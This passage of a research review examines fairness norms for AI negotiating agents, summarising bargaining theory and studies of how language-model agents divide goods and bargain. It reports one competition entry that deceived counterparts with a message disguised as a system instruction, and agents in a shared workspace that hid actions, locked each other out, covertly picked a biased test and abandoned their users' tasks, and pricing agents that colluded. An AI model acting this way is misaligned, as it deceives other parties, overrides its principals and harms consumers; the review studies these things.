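| Deal or No Deal | 61.8% | 67.5% | 88.7% |

With guidance, every proposal left both parties at least as well off as they would be with no deal. Guidance worked less well when applied from the first step, especially on the artificial data, where the score fell to 59.3%. The early estimates are too noisy to correct usefully.

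The comparison with imitation supports the plausible claim that an agent trained to copy human deals will also copy their inefficiency. But the figures for the human negotiations are weak evidence. Singh and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on the test data, which inflates the results. Their program also assumes that the possible agreements fill a quarter-circle of radius 1, whatever items the people were dividing. Dividing the guided model's reported products by its reported percentages gives a best possible product of 0.5 for both human datasets, which is the optimum on that quarter-circle if both sides get nothing without a deal. The percentages therefore seem to measure how close a result comes to the optimum on this assumed shape, and a high-scoring pair of utilities may not correspond to any division of the camping supplies.

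The method also requires information about what each party would get without a deal. On the quarter-circle, two parties with nothing to fall back on should each get 0.71. If the first claims it could get 0.4 elsewhere, the target moves to 0.81 for the first party and 0.58 for the second. A principal could therefore exploit the built-in norm by exaggerating its alternatives.

### Asking what the parties would agree to

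All these designs start with a norm the developer has chosen. *Contractualism*, a family of theories in moral philosophy, instead bases principles on what the affected people would agree to under suitable conditions. Working out such an agreement for every decision would take too much time and information, so Levine and colleagues propose *resource-rational contractualism*, in which an AI system approximates the agreement with methods that need less of both.

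The most accurate method is to bring the affected people together and let them bargain. The system can also simulate the negotiation by modelling what each person wants. With *universalisation*, which takes less effort, the system considers what would happen if everybody followed a given rule, much as *homo moralis* does. Applying a rule or precedent from an earlier agreement takes the least effort. The parties might agree on a single case, on the weight that each should give to the others' welfare, or on a rule for many similar cases.

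Levine and colleagues suggest using the Nash product to measure how good an arrangement is. The system should then choose the method m with the highest value of

E[product of everyone's gains − cost of using m]

For example, a stored rule might produce a Nash product of 4 in four cases out of five and 1 in the fifth. A simulated negotiation would match the rule in the first four cases and find an agreement worth 6 in the fifth. The simulation averages 4.4 and the rule 3.4, so the system should simulate if the penalty for the extra effort is below 1. Levine and colleagues report that a simple prompt can encourage a language model to trade effort against accuracy in this way.

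The Nash rule doesn't depend on the units of anyone's utility, but the formula does, because it subtracts a cost from the Nash product. Doubling one party's utilities raises the advantage of simulating from 1 to 2. A system facing a cost of 1.5 would then simulate a negotiation it would previously have skipped, although nobody's preferences have changed. A developer could avoid this flaw by limiting the total cost instead of subtracting it.

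In 2026, many commentaries criticized a version of the theory that describes human moral thinking. Some critics doubted that people reach moral judgments by simulating a bargain, or that they regard the results of rational bargaining as moral. These objections matter less for AI, because an engineer can use a method that people don't. Another critic pointed out that bargainers must also negotiate over moral principles and are often unsure which framework to adopt. This objection is more serious for AI, because a simulated bargain has to start with some rule for choosing the outcome.

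Critics also raised animals and future generations, who can't take part in an agreement. Unequal power creates a similar difficulty for parties that can take part. Levine and colleagues measure gains against what each party would have without cooperation, so a party that can manage well alone starts from a stronger position. They require agreements to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion, but a poor party may have few alternatives even if nobody has coerced it. They acknowledge that mutual benefit is only one possible aim, and that others would prefer principles nobody could reasonably reject, or the largest total benefit.

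### Different norms in the same negotiation

Two agents that aim for equal shares agree on the flexible contract at once, but only because their developers chose the same norm. The norms described here lead to different results. The table covers only the two contracts, without coin tosses or alternation, and assumes that the *homo moralis* agent has a κ of 1 and no special regard for its own role.

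| Norm in both agents | Original utilities | Manufacturer's utilities doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Envy and guilt (α = 5, β = 0.05) | Retailer's agent prefers volume, manufacturer's prefers flexible | Each prefers no deal to the other's choice |
| Target of 45° with a strong weight | Both prefer flexible | Each prefers its own firm's favourite |
| Fair-efficient reward | Both prefer flexible | No preference |
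| *Homo moralis* | Both prefer volume | No preference |
| Nash product | No preference | No preference |

The *homo moralis* agent applies a form of the utilitarian rule, because it prefers the contract with the better average outcome for a firm that could be in either role. If it represents the retailer and meets an agent with the fair-efficient reward, the two fail to agree, as the utilitarian and egalitarian agents did.

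Some methods let the developer choose the rule. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one in which separate agents learn to maximise a welfare function that covers both efficiency and equity. This makes the norm easier to change, but the developer still has to decide which one to use. A developer could also reward an agent for acting on several rules, like the norm-adaptive agents, though rigid opponents can exploit that flexibility.

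### Payoffs without a common unit

The table's last column shows how much some norms depend on comparing payoffs. Doubling the manufacturer's utilities changes the payoffs to (4, 2) and (2, 4) without changing what either firm wants. With the original payoffs, only the manufacturer's agent was envious enough to refuse a contract. With the new payoffs, each envious agent scores the other's favourite contract at 2 − 5 × 2 = −8 and prefers no deal. An arbitrary choice of unit can therefore turn a negotiation with one acceptable contract into one with none.

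Comparing rewards made sense in the experiments, where every agent received a reward of 1 for an apple. A retailer's profit and a hospital's shorter waiting times have no common measure. If developers train an agent to equalise raw scores, the result depends on how they happened to score each side.

Training the agent on the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule instead would remove the dependence on units, but it would also reward parties for getting extreme proposals onto the list of possible deals.

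An agent also needs to know how much the other agents are earning. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see the others' rewards. Jiang and Lu's agents could estimate the group's average by exchanging figures with their neighbours, which worked almost as well as knowing it exactly. Both methods assume the information is honest. A company could have its agent report low earnings, and partners trained to be fair would then leave it a larger share.

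### Partners from outside the training group

An agent trained to be fair may not stay fair with new partners, which is the most practical doubt about this kind of training. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) points out that in mixed-motive games, agents that can't adapt to unfamiliar partners miss chances to cooperate. It describes training with partners that follow many different policies as a promising remedy.

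The early experiments give limited evidence on this. Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable" and succeed only when the whole group feels guilt. One envious agent can keep a group cooperating by fining its partners, but those partners were still learning. Another developer's agent that had stopped learning might accept the fines and behave as before. In two of Jiang and Lu's three experiments, all the agents used copies of the same network, so each had in effect trained with itself. McKee and colleagues trained their agents in more varied populations, but tested them with members of those same populations.

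Cooperation may also depend on rewards that end with training. Baumann studied an outside planner that rewards learning agents for cooperating and adjusts the rewards by predicting how the agents will learn from them. After Baumann switched off the planner, the agents kept cooperating in some games but needed continued rewards in others. An agent that stops learning before release would not lose its fairness norm this way, but one that keeps learning from its principal's profits might gradually lose it.

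Baumann also proposes agents that roughly match how cooperative their partner is, instead of choosing between full cooperation and punishment. Such an agent could gain something from a partner that is only partly fair. But it would have to judge the partner by some standard, so it could still mistake a different idea of fairness for a lack of cooperation.

Language models can also behave inconsistently with the same partner. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' verdicts on moral dilemmas typically vary between repeated trials and can shift with superficial changes in wording. It introduces measures of whether the most advanced agents follow a coherent policy under realistic noise, and its subtitle says they lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. In repeated negotiations, an agent with a 95% chance of following its norm in any given month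 has only a 54% chance of following it for a whole year. If its partner punishes every violation, they will probably come into conflict within 14 months, even if both developers chose the same norm.

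## How language-model agents divide and bargain

Even without special training in fairness, language models have habits in how they divide things and negotiate. Researchers study these habits by asking models to divide goods between other people, asking them whether a given share is acceptable, and having them bargain with each other.

### Dividing goods between other people

In a 2007 study by the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, people looked for the fairest way to divide a few objects, sometimes along with a little money. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave the same ten problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered each problem 100 times. The models were told what every object was worth to every person, and they could leave objects unassigned.

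Hosseini and Khanna give a small example to show how the standards conflict. Objects A, B and C are worth 45, 20 and 35 to one person and 35, 40 and 25 to the other.

| Division | Utilities | Standard it meets |
|---|---|---|
| A and C to one, B to the other | 80, 40 | Highest total |
| A to one, B and C to the other | 45, 65 | Highest smaller payoff |
| A to one, B to the other, C left out | 45, 40 | Neither envies the other |
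| C to one, A to the other, B left out | 35, 35 | Exactly equal |

Both people would get less from the exactly equal division than from the second division, but people often choose it anyway. In one of the ten problems, 32.6% of people proposed the exactly equal division, making it the most common proposal. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 answers, and the other models never did.

People also used money to equalize what each person got. In another problem, three people get objects worth 45, 40 and 45 to them, with 5 units of money left to give out. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45, and 55.1% of people proposed this. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while the other models never did. Under this division, the third person still envies the first, whose object they value at 50. Giving the third person the money instead would remove the envy, but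 only 12.7% of people proposed that.

The models seemed indifferent to equality in these results partly because they had trouble finding an equal division. Hosseini and Khanna also let the models choose from a short list of divisions, mostly ones that people had favoured. GPT-4o then picked the exactly equal one in more than 60% of its answers to each of five problems, and Claude picked it in more than 70% for four of the five. Llama and Gemini still almost never picked it.

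The models' explanations suggest that they often failed to minimise inequality because they tended to hand out objects one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which rarely leads to equal totals, and because they made mistakes in comparing values. Even when Hosseini and Khanna told the models to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o minimised it in only about 17% of its answers, and the others did much worse.

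GPT-4o and Claude, then, proposed different divisions from people largely because they had trouble working out equal ones. Llama and Gemini may have applied a different standard, since they didn't choose the equal division even when it was shown to them. In a negotiation, an agent that can recognise an equal deal but can't construct one will propose something else, and its counterpart may mistake this for greed.

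### Judging one's own share

Developers have since replaced all four models. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6-Terra, as recipients of a share. They compared seven models with 150 people who had answered the same questions. In each question, four pirates divide ten objects, and the participant judges their own share.

In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the participant, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 together. This share is *proportional*, meaning that it is worth at least the total divided by the number of people, here a quarter of the treasure, or $59. The participant would still envy a pirate who held the diamond, the necklace and the radio, which the participant values at $77.

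When they could see the whole division, people and models both accepted envy-free shares most often, then proportional ones, then shares that met only weaker standards. But most of the models were stricter. Among shares that were proportional or met a weaker standard, people accepted 80% when they saw only their own objects and 86% when they saw everyone's, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33% and 19%, respectively. Its answers matched those of its human counterparts 60.9% of the time, compared with 67.4% for Phi-4, a much smaller and older model.

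In another version, participants saw how the other pirates valued the shares and could swap with one of them. When a swap would have benefited both sides, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it more than 80% of the time. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

The standard a model applied depended on the question. Han and colleagues had another model classify the written reasoning of three of the models:

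- When the models saw only their own share, they usually checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total.
- When they saw everyone's shares and valuations and had to say whether their own share was acceptable, they mostly looked for envy.
- When they had to decide whether to swap, they mostly considered only their own payoff, unless the division was already envy-free.

Two copies of the same model could therefore disagree about fairness. The retailer's developer might have its agent ask whether each offer is acceptable, while the manufacturer's developer has its agent ask whether it would prefer another contract. The agents may then apply different standards, although nobody chose different rules. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what determined its answer. People's answers also depend on the question. People called 73% of shares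 acceptable but kept only 31% when they could swap, although someone can want a better share without thinking the current one is unfair.

Han and colleagues warn that a strict agent may reject deals its principal would have accepted, because indivisible objects often can't be allocated without envy. They also fine-tuned two models on the human answers, but the models mostly learned to imitate the most common reply.

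Participants in this experiment lost nothing by turning down a share, because they were only giving an opinion. An agent that turns down an offer in a real negotiation may get nothing, so it might accept a share it would call unacceptable in a survey.

### Why a negotiation can end badly

When two agents bargain, a bad result can have several causes. Agents with weak bargaining skills may overlook a contract that both would prefer, in which case better information or a more capable model should help. If the agents' goals conflict, some of what one gains must come from the other, however well they negotiate. Even skilled agents can fail to reach a deal if they follow different fairness rules.

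Any of these causes can lead to the same impasse. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one cause while holding the others fixed, or look for mistakes that only one could explain.

### Agreements that leave gains unclaimed

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a test with 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rental. Agents exchange messages and proposed contracts for up to 20 rounds, and they have a deal when both propose the same contract. Besides the price, a contract covers terms such as delivery time or lease length, and each agent has private values for these terms. The price only moves money between the two sides, so agents can increase the total gain only through the other terms.

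Liu and colleagues tested five models, with the same model on both sides of each negotiation. The table shows the average gains as a percentage of the largest total available, counting a negotiation as zero if it failed or left either side with a loss. If two negotiators always achieved the largest total and split it equally, their combined score would be 100% and the score for the worse-off side would be 50%.

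| Model | Ran out of time | Both sides' gains | Worse-off side's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 54% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 41% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 43% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.7% | 35% | 8.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 29% | 8.5% |

The agents nearly always reached an agreement, and their contracts captured 57% to 67% of the available gains on average, depending on the model. The figures in the table are much lower. Much of the difference probably comes from deals that left one side worse off than no deal would have, since time-outs are too rare to account for it.

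Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the Pareto frontier most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4. Deals that were both close to the frontier and reasonably even made up 8.5% of Claude's agreements and 8.1% of GPT-5.4's, and no model did better than 8.9%. Liu and colleagues counted a deal as even if the product of the two sides' shares was at least 0.20, which on the frontier allows a split as lopsided as 72% to 28%. A stricter definition would lower the percentages of even deals.

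Weak skill is the more likely cause of the wasted gains. Differences between rival developers' ideas of fairness can't explain them, because both agents ran on the same model. Liu and colleagues had one of the models simulate its opponent before each move, but on a sample of tasks this raised its overall score only from 24.5 to 25.9 out of 100. The uneven splits are harder to interpret because the instructions told sellers to maximise profit "while being reasonable" and buyers to look for a good deal. An agent that took 70% of the gains wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

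Liang and Xu found much less waste in a simpler negotiation. The buyer knows how strong demand is likely to be, the seller doesn't, and the two bargain over a quantity and a payment. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and compared the results with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side draws correct conclusions from the other's offers and always makes its best reply.

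The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, ignoring delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. Under the experiment's discount factors, the delay lost them 21–34% of the possible gains. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, because an extra round between two programs may cost a real firm very little.

The difference from AgenticPay is probably due to what the agents had to discover. Liang and Xu disclosed the payoff formulas and hid only the state of demand, while in AgenticPay each side had to work out which terms the other cared about.

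Liang and Xu also found that the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest. Fairness can hardly explain this mistake, and neither can hard bargaining, because the losing side would have been better off rejecting the deal. A firm could catch such contracts by having a separate program check the profit before its agent signs.

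### Knowing what the other side wants

If agents waste gains only because priorities are hidden, revealing the priorities should help. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* with agents negotiating ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery and warranty. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and the team repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. In some negotiations, the buyer's agent, the seller's agent or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The team ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

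A skilled seller that knows the buyer cares most about quick delivery will offer it in return for a higher price. But when only the language-model seller had the list of the buyer's priorities, it gave up more than it gained, so the buyer's average result improved and the seller's got worse. Telling each side the other's priorities raised their combined score only from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side scores 0 at its walk-away point and 1 at its ideal contract.

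In their written reasoning, the agents identified the other side's priorities early and accurately, and they adjusted their offers toward what they thought it wanted. But they didn't consistently ask for something they valued in return. The final contracts depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on what the agents valued.

Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name a concession and a demand before each offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. The experiment is good evidence of weak bargaining skill, because the agents had the relevant facts and still didn't use them well. It can't entirely rule out that sellers gave so much away out of generosity, but generosity wouldn't explain why the opening price had so much influence.

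*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder problem, in which one party secretly wants the talks to fail. Five parties negotiate over a project with five issues and four options for each, giving 1,024 possible packages. A deal needs four votes, so the saboteur can't block one alone, but if it votes no, all the others have to agree. It also has to look like an honest party with demanding standards.

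The same parties meet repeatedly to discuss new projects. After each game, every agent rates how far it trusts the others, and these ratings are all that it carries into the next game. One of the methods Sarker and colleagues tried counts good and bad conduct. In its basic form,

trust = (good observations + 1) / (good observations + bad observations + 2)

so a party with no record gets 50%, and one with three good observations and one bad gets 67%. The version in the experiment also gives older observations less weight.

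Agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but this alone didn't significantly increase the number of agreements. When Sarker and colleagues also told the agents how to use their ratings, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points. This design separates the effects of a hostile goal from those of poor use of information better than most designs do, because the saboteur was present with and without the guidance. The improvement therefore shows that honest agents had been failing to act on what they knew.

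However, agents sometimes reach invalid agreements, in which a party accepts less than its own minimum. Sarker and colleagues report that when GPT-5.4-Mini answered without reasoning step by step, it reached a deal in 99.5% of baseline games, but the rate of invalid agreements was 67.8%. With reasoning, the deal rate was 95.5% and the rate of invalid agreements was 14.7%.

### Stronger models and better terms

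Weak bargaining can also hurt one side more than the other. In the Project Deal trial, Anthropic ran four versions of its office marketplace at the same time. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5. One of these two was the only version that led to real exchanges, and it produced the 186 deals struck for the 69 employees. In the other two versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

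People with Opus agents made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference is more than a fifth of the $12 median price. In the most striking case, an Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35.

These differences hardly showed up in people's judgements. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

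The participants had seen the results of all four markets when they answered, so they had more to compare than customers usually do. A few dollars either way may leave a price within the range people consider reasonable. The ratings are also a weak test of fairness overall, because the two ends of the scale mean unfair to opposite sides. Equal numbers of deals rated 2 and 6 would average 4, the same as deals everyone thought were fair.

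Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their items, but they had also started with much higher asking prices. After Anthropic accounted for that, the remaining difference of about $1 was not statistically significant. The patience settings in Liang and Xu's experiment had a much larger effect, perhaps because they changed what an agent believed it would lose by waiting, whereas an instruction to be tough mainly changes its manner.

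Anthropic randomly assigned the models in the mixed markets, so the comparison is good evidence that the model caused the difference, but it doesn't show how. Haiku may have been worse at spotting a good price or more willing to treat a modest offer as fair.

Liang and Xu's results suggest that capability doesn't fully explain bargaining outcomes. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Each buyer and seller had equal ability, and all the models played the same game, so differences in skill between the two sides can't explain the 30-point gap between OpenAI's and Alibaba's models.

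The pattern continued when the companies' strongest models bargained with each other. As a seller, Google's Gemini kept 48% of the gains, while Qwen, also a highly capable model, kept only 27%. Among models from the same company, the stronger one did better, as in Project Deal. For example, replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the buyer lowered the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%.

A model that consistently gives buyers 70% might have a convention about what buyers deserve, or it might concede easily when it sells, and the shares alone can't show which. The shares also depend on how the agents communicate. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. A fixed rule about who deserves what should produce the same split with or without conversation, so at least part of that model's usual split comes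 from the conversation.

### Agents with incompatible assignments

Every party could gain from a deal in all of these negotiations except the one with a saboteur. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agents' assignments could not all succeed. Three copies of the same Claude model worked in a shared workspace, each told to convert the same program into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model it tested, and each run lasted up to four hours.

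All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The agents undid each other's work, hid their actions and tried to shut each other out. Some conflicts ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, and some ended when all but one gave up. In others the agents called a truce, either by standing down or by agreeing on a way to decide. With Mythos 5, one of the newer models, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled.

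The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some runs an agent won by force and later reversed what it had done. Anthropic found that greater capability didn't reliably make agents more cooperative and could let them take forceful action sooner.

The assignments conflicted in the same way in every run, but the endings varied greatly from model to model, so conflicting goals made a dispute likely but didn't determine how it would end. The agents that reached a truce had often recognised that the others were following different instructions and weren't hostile. The rest made much the same mistake as the tit-for-tat agents that mistook an honest difference for cheating and punished it.

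In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest over which language made the program perform best. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would appear neutral but would probably favour Rust, and it warned itself in its private reasoning against being seen as "metric shopping". Rust won, and the losers gave up their assignments. This agent knowingly favoured a convenient standard, whereas people in the lawsuit experiments apparently did so without noticing.

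A truce also may not serve the principals. The losing agents abandoned their users' requests because of a procedure that no user had approved. In many of the other truces, the agents asked a person to step in, which is a better response when instructions are incompatible.

Agents can reach agreement much faster when someone else bears the cost. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods at competing prices, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could communicate privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without a private channel, by watching the public listings.

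### Looking for different fairness rules

None of these bargaining studies shows that rival fairness rules caused an impasse between language models. Most had little chance of finding one, because they paired copies of the same model, which probably shared any conventions they had. The differences Liang and Xu found between companies' models are the most likely sign of rival conventions. But only about 1% of all their negotiations failed, even though some pairs combined models from different companies.

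One possible reason is that today's agents are so eager to agree that they don't hold out for a principle. If so, disagreement about fairness would change how much each agent gets but wouldn't prevent a deal. Han and colleagues' models rejected most imperfect shares when asked for an opinion, whereas Liang and Xu's eventually accepted almost anything, and the weakest accepted contracts that lost money. The studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model's fairness judgements in a survey may not predict how it bargains.

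A more direct test could use the original supply contract. Researchers would show both agents all the payoffs and ask each in private which contract is fair. They would then have the agents negotiate, and repeat the experiment with the agents representing the opposite firms. An agent that follows a fairness rule should defend the same contract for either firm, while one that only pursues its client's interests should switch. If the agents defended different contracts on principle and the talks failed, neither hidden information nor their clients' interests would explain the failure. Researchers could also pair each agent with a copy of itself to check that it can close a deal when both sides have the same idea of fairness.

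## Whether fair agents can compete with ruthless ones

A company can usually change its negotiating agent's instructions or replace the agent, so if a fairness norm costs the company money, the company has a reason to remove it. The norm will probably last only if it earns back what it costs, if competitors' agents follow it too, or if someone with authority requires it.

Suppose the retailer in the supply contract can deploy either a fair agent, which always proposes the flexible contract, or a ruthless one, which insists on the volume contract. The fair agent earns 2 every time, because the manufacturer has no reason to refuse the contract it prefers. The ruthless agent earns 4 from a manufacturer that settles for 1, and nothing from one that walks away. The ruthless agent therefore earns more on average if fewer than half of manufacturers walk away.

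### A competition between negotiating agents

The best evidence that ruthless agents lose deals comes from a competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran and described in *PNAS* in 2026. Entrants wrote instructions for agents, which then negotiated with each other in a round robin. The published study covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026). A 2025 preprint covers about 120,000 and gives more detail about the method.

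In the preprint's final round, the agents negotiated over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The chair negotiation was only about price, while the other two involved several issues, which left room for useful trades. Vaccaro and colleagues judged the agents on how much they claimed for themselves, how much total value they created, how their counterparts felt afterwards, and how quickly they reached a deal.

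The team had GPT-4.5 read each agent's instructions and score how strongly they emphasised warmth and dominance, each from 0 to 100. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs, while dominance meant being assertive and competitive. An agent could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated some of the instructions as a check.

Warm agents reached deals more often. In the negotiations with several issues, they earned fewer points in the deals they closed but more points overall, because they avoided impasse.

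One agent, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to use ruthless tactics and treat fairness as unimportant. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value because so many of its negotiations failed. A fair agent that splits every gain equally and closes 81% of its negotiations, the rate one of the most successful entries achieved, would average 40.5% of the available gains. An agent that takes 70% of the gains from each deal would have to close 58% of its negotiations to do as well.

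A ruthless agent's success therefore depends heavily on how often its partners walk away. The competition may have encouraged them to, because the organisers told every agent that it could leave without a deal. In Liang and Xu's experiment, by contrast, only about 1% of negotiations failed. Those agents weren't facing opponents told to be ruthless, but if partners left ruthless opponents that rarely too, ruthlessness would lose an agent few deals.

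The link between warmth and success is also only a correlation. Entrants wrote their own instructions, and those who made them warm may also have made them better in other ways. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer models have long surpassed.

### A warm agent can still take most of the gain

A warm manner of negotiating doesn't guarantee a fair result. The retailer's agent could thank the manufacturer's agent, ask about its factory and sympathise with its costs, then insist on the volume contract as firmly as before. A curt agent that offered the flexible contract in its first message would score low on warmth but be fairer by the egalitarian rule.

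One agent in the competition, "Therapist 2.0", was much like the first of these. It was told to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned to get "every drop of value you can out of this deal". It reached deals, created value, claimed value for itself and left its counterparts satisfied.

The results for dominance support the same conclusion. Dominant agents earned more in the deals they closed but created less value with their counterparts, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal. The competition therefore gives a company a reason to make its agent polite, but much less reason to make it claim a smaller share. None of the four criteria measured how evenly the agents divided the gains.

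"Inject+Voss", the agent that claimed the most value in the preprint's results, did so by deceiving its counterpart. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, telling the counterpart to list three offers, from an opening one to its best and final one. The message said Inject+Voss would not see the answer, but Inject+Voss then used it to press for better terms.

Counterparts rated Inject+Voss in the bottom 4% of the competition, which hurt its ranking because the organisers counted those ratings. A company that dealt with each counterpart only once, and cared only about its own profit, might have chosen it over the winner. Better security would remove much of Inject+Voss's advantage without making either agent fairer.

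### Trading books

Ruthless agents had a slight advantage in a later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. After each person chatted for about five minutes about what they liked to read, their agent bargained with the others on an open trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books, which let the researchers check how well the agents represented them. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

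According to NDTV Profit, which cites the Financial Times, agents told to be ruthless did slightly better than the others. Cooperative agents sometimes accepted books their principals liked less so that everyone would get one. NDTV Profit gives no figures for the difference, so it is hard to say how much a principal would gain from a ruthless agent.

The book market result doesn't contradict the competition result, because the two studies tested different behavior. Warm agents in the competition were friendly but didn't necessarily give anything up. Cooperative agents in the book market sometimes accepted a worse result for their own principal to improve someone else's, which is closer to following a fairness norm.

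Refusals also had different consequences. An agent that drove its counterpart away in the competition got nothing from that negotiation, while on an open trading floor it could approach someone else. Being able to leave protects the victims of ruthless agents, but it also helps a ruthless agent whose first partner refuses.

The two studies also used different measures of success. The competition gave credit for leaving a counterpart satisfied, whereas a ranking of books measures only how well an agent served its own principal. Anthropic's reruns show the effect of instructions more clearly, because the researchers could change the instructions while keeping the participants and books the same. However, all of Anthropic's agents ran on Claude models, so the experiment doesn't show how a cooperative agent would fare against one running on another developer's model.

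Suppose two people want the same book, and each values it at 10, an acceptable alternative at 6 and no book at 0. If both their agents cooperate, each person gets an acceptable book, worth 6. If only one agent is ruthless, its user gets 10 and the other person gets 0. If both are ruthless, each person has an even chance of getting 10 or 0, which averages 5. Each person does better with a ruthless agent, whichever kind the other has, but both do better when both agents cooperate than when both are ruthless. In such a market, a norm of cooperation lasts only if the participants can hold each other to it.

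The advantage of being ruthless may have been small because the agents had limited knowledge of their principals. An agent's ranking of the books matched its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. An agent that holds out for the book it thinks its principal prefers would get only 22% of the benefit a perfectly informed agent would get (61% right minus 39% wrong), assuming a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains. Agents that knew their principals better might gain more from being ruthless.

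An agent's model affected its results more than its instructions did, as in Anthropic's earlier trial, Project Deal. In that trial, the average price was $24.18 when the seller had the stronger model, Opus, and the buyer had the weaker one, Haiku, compared with $18.63 when both had Opus. These averages cover different items, so the model doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a company that wants better terms may gain more from upgrading its model than from removing a fairness norm.

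### When refusing a bad deal pays

A fair agent needs partners that will refuse a ruthless one, but a partner loses money by refusing. Nowak, Page and Sigmund studied how such refusals could become common in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (2000). In their model, each player has an amount it offers as proposer and a minimum it accepts as responder, and successful strategies spread through the population.

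If nobody knows how anyone behaved in the past, a responder that refuses low offers only loses money. Responders therefore come to accept less, and proposers offer less. Fair offers can spread if proposers can find out which offers a responder has accepted before. A responder that accepts a low offer then gets more low offers, so refusing one loses money now but can lead to higher offers later.

In the supply contract example, suppose every retailer is selfish and proposes a contract that the manufacturer can only accept or refuse. Some manufacturers are firm and accept only the flexible contract, while the rest accept anything. The retailer knows the manufacturer's record with probability w. If it knows that the manufacturer is firm, it offers the flexible contract, because getting 2 is better than getting nothing. Otherwise it demands the volume contract, as long as most manufacturers accept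 it.

A firm manufacturer then averages 2w, while one that accepts anything gets 1, so the firm one does better if w is greater than 1/2. Once more than half of manufacturers are firm, even a retailer that knows nothing about its partner does better to offer the flexible contract. Firm manufacturers then always get 2 and the others average 2 − w, so even a small chance of being recognised keeps firmness worthwhile. Fair offers become normal in this example even though no retailer cares about fairness.

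Companies usually keep the terms of their contracts secret, which keeps w low. Publishing the terms would raise w but could also help sellers collude. Anthropic's pricing agents used public listings to match each other's prices. An agent with a bad record might also return under a new name, unless the record is attached to its principal.

A reputation for firmness helps an agent whether or not its demand is fair. If only retailers had known records, a retailer that had accepted nothing but the volume contract would get it from every selfish manufacturer. Visible records support a fair division only if the side that would otherwise lose can build a reputation too.

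### Populations with different moral rewards

Nowak and colleagues assumed that successful strategies spread. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) instead had agents learn from rewards as they repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners they could choose. Some agents learned only from their own payoffs, while others had rewards based on moral ideas, such as the total payoff, equality, or a norm against defecting on a partner that had cooperated. Some populations also contained antisocial agents.

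Certain kinds of moral agents steered selfish ones towards cooperation. This is possible because agents can choose their partners, so a selfish agent that defects can lose profitable ones.

Moral rewards differ in how well they protect the agent that has them. Take the payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one player defects:

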